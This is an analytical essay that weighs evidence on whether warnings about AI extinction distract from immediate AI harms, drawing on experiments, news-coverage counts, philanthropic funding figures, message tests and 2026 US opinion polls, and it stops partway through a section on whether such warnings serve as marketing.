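According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. A ministry that runs an exercise on the theft of a powerful AI model, for instance, uses staff time that it could have spent on other work, such as checking whether its own benefits software treats applicants fairly. The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 relied on this idea, as did many other critics that year. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. Swoboda and colleagues report that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks this shift suits technology companies and political leaders who have failed to deal with AI's present problems.

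"Attention" can mean people's worries, newspaper space, research money or legislators' time. The hypothesis is therefore four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| People who hear about extinction worry less about immediate harms | Experiments or surveys that measure both worries |
| News outlets cover immediate harms less | Fewer articles on them than there would otherwise have been |
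| Donors and researchers neglect immediate harms | Grants and careers that would otherwise have gone to them |
| Legislators neglect immediate harms | Hearings, bills and staff time that would otherwise have gone to them |

Newspapers could cover superintelligence heavily while their readers stay just as worried about their jobs. A few well-funded advisers could also persuade a legislature to spend a session on extreme risks without changing public opinion. For any of the four, critics have to show that immediate harms get less attention than they would have without the focus on existential risk, not just that existential risk gets a lot of attention.

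### What headlines do to people's worries

The best evidence about people's worries comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose which results to count as tests after seeing the data.

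Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate dangers, and the third only about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone or politics.

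In Study 1, in February, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them, a measure they call capability. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. So in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons one question about how likely each problem was within ten years and another about its impact if it occurred. In Study 3, in June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans. The existential headlines had the following effects.

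| Judgement | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability for existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability for immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
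| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If all were false, about three would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P-values upwards.

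The headlines did make AI seem more capable of existential harm. If they had also distracted people, their effects on views of immediate harms should have been negative, but six of the seven are positive. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, and that result still holds easily after the adjustment. A frightening story about AI may make AI in general look more dangerous.

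The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, but missing the conventional threshold of 0.05 so narrowly is a weak reason to dismiss the result. A stronger reason to doubt it is that more people answered the same question in Study 3, and the result was a small rise.

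Together, the two studies do not rule out a small effect. Calculations from Study 3's published figures suggest that neither likelihood nor impact ratings are likely to have fallen by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. If Study 2's estimate for impact is about as precise as Study 3's, the two average to a fall of 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is consistent with no effect or a very small one.

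Participants in every group of Study 3 rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This is odd, because existential harms include human extinction. A scale that stops at ten may not leave people enough room to express the difference in impact, in which case it may also miss changes in how they compare the two.

Another problem with using rating scales to test for distraction is that they let people raise one worry without lowering another. In a stricter test, participants would divide 100 hours of parliamentary time among AI's dangers, so that more time for one meant less for the others, and researchers would check whether the headlines changed the division. Participants in the first two studies did rank the outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

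The participants also saw the headlines only once, and they were members of an online panel who had agreed to read them. Many had presumably heard the warnings already by 2024, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, not a year of them. The studies predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, which were more specific and reached far more people. Study 3 is a useful check on the other two, but a replication by a different team would be more convincing.

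Even a perfect version of this experiment would provide no evidence about editors, donors or legislators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, rightly counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

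### The finite pool of worry

The distraction hypothesis rests on a more general theory in psychology, the "finite pool of worry". According to this theory, people have a limited capacity for concern, so a new threat reduces their concern about old ones. *Credible Threat*, which compares how people see coronavirus and climate change, also calls this a "worry budget".

The COVID-19 pandemic severely tested whether worry about a new threat displaces worry about an existing one, because it arrived suddenly and affected so many people. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. In the second survey, respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

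Other studies suggest that one worry can displace another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites some evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for this theory mixed.

The results are clearer if one separates worry from attention, since someone can stop reading about a problem for a few months and still be just as worried about it. People talked about climate change much less after the pandemic began, both on Twitter and in the news. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) describes earlier research that combined people's own reports of what they paid attention to with Twitter and news data. That research supported the idea of a limited pool much more strongly for attention than for worry. In another study the paper cites, attention to climate change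 later recovered towards its old level.

Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry, so their result is roughly what one would expect from the climate research. It doesn't rule out that talk of extinction takes up space in the news. But extinction and biased algorithms are both AI topics, so a reader who becomes interested in AI because of a warning about extinction may go on to read about facial recognition. COVID-19 was less likely to lead readers to climate change in this way, because the two subjects have little to do with each other.

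In late 2023, an AI governance analyst examined Google searches since January 2022 for signs that talk of extinction draws attention from current harms. The analyst admitted to being closer to those who worry about extinction than to those who focus on current harms. Searches for most of the current harms studied, and for many of the people and organisations working on them, were more frequent after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before.

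That could just mean that everything to do with AI was getting more popular, so the analyst also tried to hold general interest in AI constant. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was then associated with increases of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.2 for algorithmic bias, and with decreases of 0.1 for AI ethics and 0.3 for copyright. Most of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method also assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which the analyst conceded is false. A single lawsuit or product launch, for example, could affect both. These figures make a large and general loss of interest implausible, but they don't show whether there was a small loss or a small gain.

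### News coverage

Total coverage of AI was not fixed either. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counts articles about AI on 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites from the end of May 2022 to the end of May 2023. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release of ChatGPT to 842 afterwards.

This matters because the share of coverage that goes to immediate harms can fall while the amount rises. If half of the 132 articles had been about immediate harms and that share had then dropped to a fifth, the number of such articles would still have risen from 66 to 168 a month. A critic could reply that readers notice what dominates the news, not how many articles exist. Both are reasonable ways to measure attention, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether immediate harms lost out. The count also ends just as the Center for AI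 Safety published its statement, so it reflects the effect of ChatGPT more than the effect of warnings.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the best figures on the balance between the topics. The researchers collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

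| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appears in about 1,180 of these articles. Even if each one replaced an article about something else, other subjects would have had only about 8 per cent more articles without them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that coverage of extinction crowded immediate harms out of the news.

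The figure has several limitations. It is an average over almost three years, so it could hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction was covered heavily. It gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph deep inside a business report. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. When they checked 1,060 of GPT-4o's classifications, about 15 per cent were plainly wrong. Some of the "societal" articles are about job losses that may never happen, so the category isn't a pure measure of present harm. None of these problems looks big enough to reverse a ratio of seven to one, though they could change it considerably.

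An outlet's politics seem to make more difference to which harms it covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found socioeconomic and environmental harms in 36.7 per cent of articles in left-leaning American outlets and 25.7 per cent of those in right-leaning ones. That gap is larger than the whole share of existential risk in the researchers' global sample. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination, but often meant chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

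News about the AI industry also competes with present harms for coverage. A Reuters Institute team studied British coverage in 2018, years before the extinction statement, and found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. People from industry made up a third of the sources, almost twice as many as academics, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. If coverage of immediate harms is thin, product launches are at least as plausible a cause as talk of extinction, and they already took up space when hardly any newspaper wrote about p(doom).

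### Money and researchers

The news covers immediate harms more than extinction risk, but philanthropic funding seems to favour extinction risk by a wide margin.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026 by the grant-making platform Manifund, lists the main donors to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. The total for all listed funders is roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

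For comparison, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced in October 2025 that they would spend $500 million over five years on Humanity AI, an initiative whose areas include work, education, democracy and the arts (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). This spending would average $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the AI safety total for 2025 and about a twentieth of the total for 2026.

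The categories don't exactly match the two sides of the debate. The bulletin includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological threats. The $1 billion from Coefficient Giving is for catastrophic risks generally. Humanity AI is only one source of money for work on immediate harms. Governments, universities and AI companies also pay for research on bias, privacy and fraud, so a full count could look quite different.

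A large gap also isn't evidence that one field took money from the other, because that depends on what the donors would have done otherwise. Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes and grew partly out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. If its founders had never heard of existential risk from AI, the money might well have gone to malaria nets or some other established cause, and there is no particular reason to think it would have gone to work on algorithmic bias. The foundations behind Humanity AI are different donors with different interests.

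Funding for well-known critics does not appear to have collapsed. The analyst who examined Google searches also found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, just after the wave of extinction warnings. This raised its annual funding from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Annual funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, and Humanity AI followed two years later. The warnings may have helped by making AI an urgent subject for foundations that had ignored it. Although the figures rule out a steep decline, these donors might have given more if the public debate had been only about present harms.

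Voters' worries probably matter more for public spending. *Credible Threat* found that people who saw coronavirus or climate change as a greater threat were more willing to have the government fund research on it, even after allowing for their politics. If the same is true of AI, and if warnings of extinction don't reduce people's concern about immediate harms, support for public spending on those harms shouldn't fall either.

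Researchers are harder to split between fields than money, since a person can usually have only one full-time job. Some AI safety funding is meant to get people to change careers. Coefficient Giving pays for training, mentoring and career advice, and until September 2026 it ran a programme of career-change grants, which then moved to BlueDot Impact. A computer scientist who takes such a grant can't spend the same year auditing hiring software. But AI ethics loses her only if she would otherwise have worked in that field, and she might have gone to an AI company or a bank. This part of the hypothesis is therefore plausible but unproven. Testing it would require following the people who applied for these grants, including those who didn't get them, and comparing their careers.

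### Time in government

Legislative time is the most obviously limited resource that talk of extinction could take from present harms. A committee can't use the same hearing time for both superintelligence and wrongful arrests. The imbalance in funding may matter even if it takes nothing from other work, because an organisation with more staff can send officials more briefings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible.

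The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a clearer example than most of extinction risk drawing attention from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to play down those other problems, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if others then do their part, but we can't tell from one meeting's agenda whether they did.

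A law can address both extinction and present harms more easily than a meeting can, since one bill can contain rules about both biological weapons and biased hiring. This is partly why Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor had called the extinction warnings counterproductive, changed his mind about distraction. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the paper tests, from the effect on the coalitions that try to influence policy. He didn't think events had confirmed the worry about coalitions either. He saw many cases, starting with President Biden's 2023 executive order, in which AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

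His admission carries some weight because it goes against his own side, but it is one observer's reading of a few years of American politics. A proper test would count the hours that particular committees spent on each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, and compare the results with those for committees in countries where the warnings got less publicity. It would also need to separate the warnings' effect from that of ChatGPT, which had given legislators many reasons to talk about AI a few months earlier.

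## How the public responds to warnings of extinction

Legislators tend to spend time on what voters care about, so the effect of extinction warnings on policy depends partly on how the public responds. People may come to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, worry about it, rank it among the country's most important problems, support a policy to prevent it, or act, for instance by signing a petition or changing their vote. A warning that prompts one of these responses may not prompt the next.

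People can believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction without ranking it among the most important issues. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2 per cent who expected it and named AI. So roughly 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters named AI as a top issue.

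Jain and a colleague think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some of the 27 per cent may also have held the belief loosely, since telling a pollster that humanity is likely to die out has no consequences for the respondent.

### A contest between messages

Campaigners who want the public to demand regulation need to know which warnings work best. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

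The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message scores high if participants picked it as most compelling much more often than as least compelling, and about zero if they picked it equally often for both.

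Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk ranking last.

Forced choices have an advantage over ratings because respondents cannot score every message highly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries in June 2025, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People report about equal concern for the two subjects, but when they have to choose between messages, they choose those about jobs far more often.

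The scores only rank the 18 messages against one another, so they don't show how many, if any, would persuade someone to telephone their representative. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but they didn't give anyone a petition to sign. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt that the top-ranked message would lead to political action, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

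Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, mental health scored about zero. A better-written warning of extinction might likewise have done better, although the researchers conclude that theme matters more than wording. Their summary also overstates the result by ranking existential risk last "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it ranked last or second to last for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

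The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they openly want to mobilize the public. They therefore have an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious interest in showing that warnings of extinction do worse than other messages, since they believe the danger is real. They hope that public anger about immediate harms will lead to measures such as safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

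Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, scored higher than messages about inequality and mental health, which are problems people already have. Whether a harm is immediate or extreme therefore doesn't fully explain the results. One explanation is that people can easily picture a weapon, whereas inequality and loss of control are both diffuse. If so, abstraction put people off more than high stakes did. But the researchers warn that worries about international security at the time probably raised the scores for weapons.

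### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the public's indifference. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers admit that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", because nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI.

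The explanation about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a 1989 experiment, judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455 for an alleged prostitute, while other judges set $50. The experiment tested how people punish those who break social norms, and it takes several further steps to conclude that voters will ignore a warning about AI. The theory is also in some doubt. Researchers in Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of its classic results, although the theory's defenders dispute how the project handled the data.

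In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on frightening messages and found that such messages generally do change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They work better when they also tell people about something effective they can do. Warnings of extinction often leave this out, as the Center for AI Safety's statement did, and the omission may put people off more than the mention of death does.

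The message test doesn't fit the explanation well either. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and so did the theme of children, since focus groups repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because people remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That fits their point about personal experience, but the film's success weakens their point about mortality, because it showed mass death and people still paid attention.

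Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, is well established. If something doubles every four months, it is eight times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three. Someone who expected the first year's increase to repeat each year would predict only a 22-fold rise. A reader who makes this mistake will find *AI 2027* far-fetched, because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. The bias may also explain why people don't feel the danger is urgent. But it doesn't explain why they respond more strongly to job loss than to extinction, because a message can warn of extinction without mentioning growth, and AI's effect on jobs depends on the same growth in ability.

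For the third explanation, Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the self-reference effect, in which people remember a word better if they have considered whether it describes them. The effect offers only indirect support, because people can remember a message without acting on it.

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem unlikely or distant in time, space or social terms. Extinction by AI seems unlikely and distant in time, but not in space or socially, since it would include the listener and everyone they know. People who think abstractly also tend to consider whether something is desirable rather than how it would work in practice. That could explain why someone would readily endorse a pause in AI development but do nothing to bring one about. In research on climate change, however,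 messages that make the problem seem closer have had mixed results, so a more vivid or local warning about AI wouldn't necessarily lead to action.

Internet searches give some evidence of how people respond when no pollster is prompting them. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but were rare even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025. They then rose, along with searches about suicide, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues think people responded because they could imagine losing a child. That seems likely, although politicians were also taking up the subject, and their proposals may have prompted some of the searches for regulation.

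### An hour at Harvard

Most of these messages were only a sentence or two long, whereas a longer encounter gives people time to hear the reasons and the objections. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

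Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of participants chose the same range both times. With 89 participants, the median is the 45th answer in order of size, so it can move to the next range when only a few people change their answers.

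People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result for experts is based on only two people. The pattern in the other groups is clearer, and it makes sense that newcomers would learn more from an introduction. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would produce some of the same pattern.

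People's answers rose between the two surveys, but the study had no control group. Some of the audience may have given higher answers because an author had just argued for them, even though the survey was anonymous. That author was one of the two researchers, and the other ran the discussion. The audience was also unusual because it had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Its median estimate was already 50 per cent before anyone spoke, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent. People who are less interested might react quite differently, or might not attend such an event.

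Nobody can say whether the audience's estimates became more accurate. Their confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise, 0.80, among people who had known only a little beforehand. An hour seems a short time to become much surer about a question that divides experts. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration barely changed their estimates after eight weeks. They were mostly experienced forecasters, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a first encounter with the argument may have more effect than many later ones.

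The event could change few people's priorities, because 93 per cent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether people intended to take any action, or survey the audience again weeks later.

### The polls of September 2026

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that Politico commissioned from the London firm Public First in the same month. A third poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed at the end of the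 month. The table gives the main questions and answers.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue because of the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
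| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would it be a good or a bad thing to slow down AI development? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |

Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the sample size for the Quinnipiac poll. Journalists combined answers in their headlines, reporting that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and 73 per cent were concerned.

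Neither total measures how many people expect extinction, because someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity, and "moderate" is as vague as "negligible". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent of respondents to an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post said there was a "high risk" of extinction. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent had called extinction likely. The share of Americans who take the danger seriously therefore ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending mostly on how the pollster words the question.

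When polls list several dangers, extinction ranks low. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 per cent of many jobs disappearing, 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 per cent of greater economic inequality. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar order of worries. This ranking fits the message test, but the public is hardly indifferent to extinction, since a third of the country calls it a high risk.

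Support for regulating AI is broad, but it falls as the proposals become more drastic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A politician could cite the same poll in support of safety standards and against such a halt.

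### What people already thought

Polls suggest that most of Americans' opposition to AI predates the warnings of September 2026. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters about AI. Three-quarters thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 72 per cent wanted to slow its development, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Kestin and Soares add that 70 per cent in the same poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. In an October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe.

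Those figures are higher than the 55 per cent who favoured slowing down in September 2026 and the 48 per cent who favoured a pause. The questions were different, so the gap doesn't mean that support has fallen. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause, and its question mentioned safety but not the benefits people might lose. Public First gave a reason for each side, and more than a fifth of people said they didn't know. But comparing these polls can't show that the warnings increased support for a pause.

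Only a repeated question can reliably show a change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53 per cent did. At least on this question, opinion had worsened well before the September warnings and did not worsen further after them. Worry about jobs may better explain the decline, since 70 per cent of Americans in the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities.

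When Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question in August and September, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent. With samples of this size, a difference of up to about four points could easily be chance.

One possible change for the worse is that opinion is dividing along party lines. In the 2023 poll, about three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could threaten human existence. In the October 2026 poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Between the two polls, President Trump called the warnings a hoax. The questions were again different, so the gap may come partly from the wording, since people who agree that something is possible can still disagree about how likely it is. Public First found a smaller divide, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and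 60 per cent of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) emphasized how close the two sides were. If the divide grows, voters may start to judge warnings more by which party repeats them and less by the reasons behind them.

### Whether 2026 disproved the message test

Trippenbach and colleagues claimed in 2025 that campaigns about existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". A year later, most Americans had heard such warnings and a majority wanted to slow AI down. This doesn't refute the claim, because supporting an AI slowdown in a poll isn't mobilization, and a majority had supported one since 2023.

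Even if opinion did move, the warnings were not the only possible cause. The Hugging Face hack had become public over the summer, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Public First began interviewing for its poll within days of their statements. People who became worried that week might have been reacting to the idea of extinction, to the hack, or to companies asking for restraint in their own industry. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

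To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign people to see the extinction warning, a report of the hack, both or neither, and then offer everyone the chance to email their representative. If the warning worked only alongside the report, campaigners could conclude that such warnings need a concrete example to make people act. That would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people respond to dangers they can easily picture. If the warning worked just as well alone, that would count against their theory.

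The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were an uncontrolled test of whether warnings that AI might kill everyone affect which issues voters prioritize and how they act. After two months of such warnings, AI was not the main issue of the election. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), which leaves at most about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. The exit polls that CBS News (2026) published had the same two issues at the top.

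However, AI did affect how people voted, through the issue of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas had made the subject central to their campaigns, and both won. Data centres are among the most concrete aspects of AI, since each has an address and makes noise, and a local politician can promise to stop it.

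This supports the advice to start from what people can see around them, but it doesn't rule out that fear of extinction also matters. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centres, and some of them may have been thinking of that risk. But CBS's earlier polling suggests most of the opposition came from concern about the environment and local resources.

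## Whose power and interests the warnings serve

About a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll of September 2026 thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are marketing their products. Critics often add that the warnings favour rules that burden smaller companies and open models, and that they move decisions from the public to a few experts or security officials. These three accusations need separate evidence, because a company could use a frightening announcement to win customers without wanting any new law, and security officials could take over AI policy even if every company objected.

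### Fear as advertising

Companies don't usually tell customers that their products are dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing in a slick report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks AI companies have been doing much the same.

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in the magazine Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing." Businesses that hear AI could end civilization may conclude that it is powerful and that they will fall behind without it. Calo believes that most people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement are sincerely worried, so on his account a warning can work as advertising even if nobody intends it to. He adds that companies find it cheaper to talk about a hypothetical danger than to fix the errors, bias and energy use of the systems they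 already sell.

A Ford truck that catches fire is a worse truck, but a model that can find flaws in other people's software is both dangerous and valuable. Warnings about what AI can do may therefore attract buyers. Warnings that developers can't control AI are less obviously good for business, since few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions.

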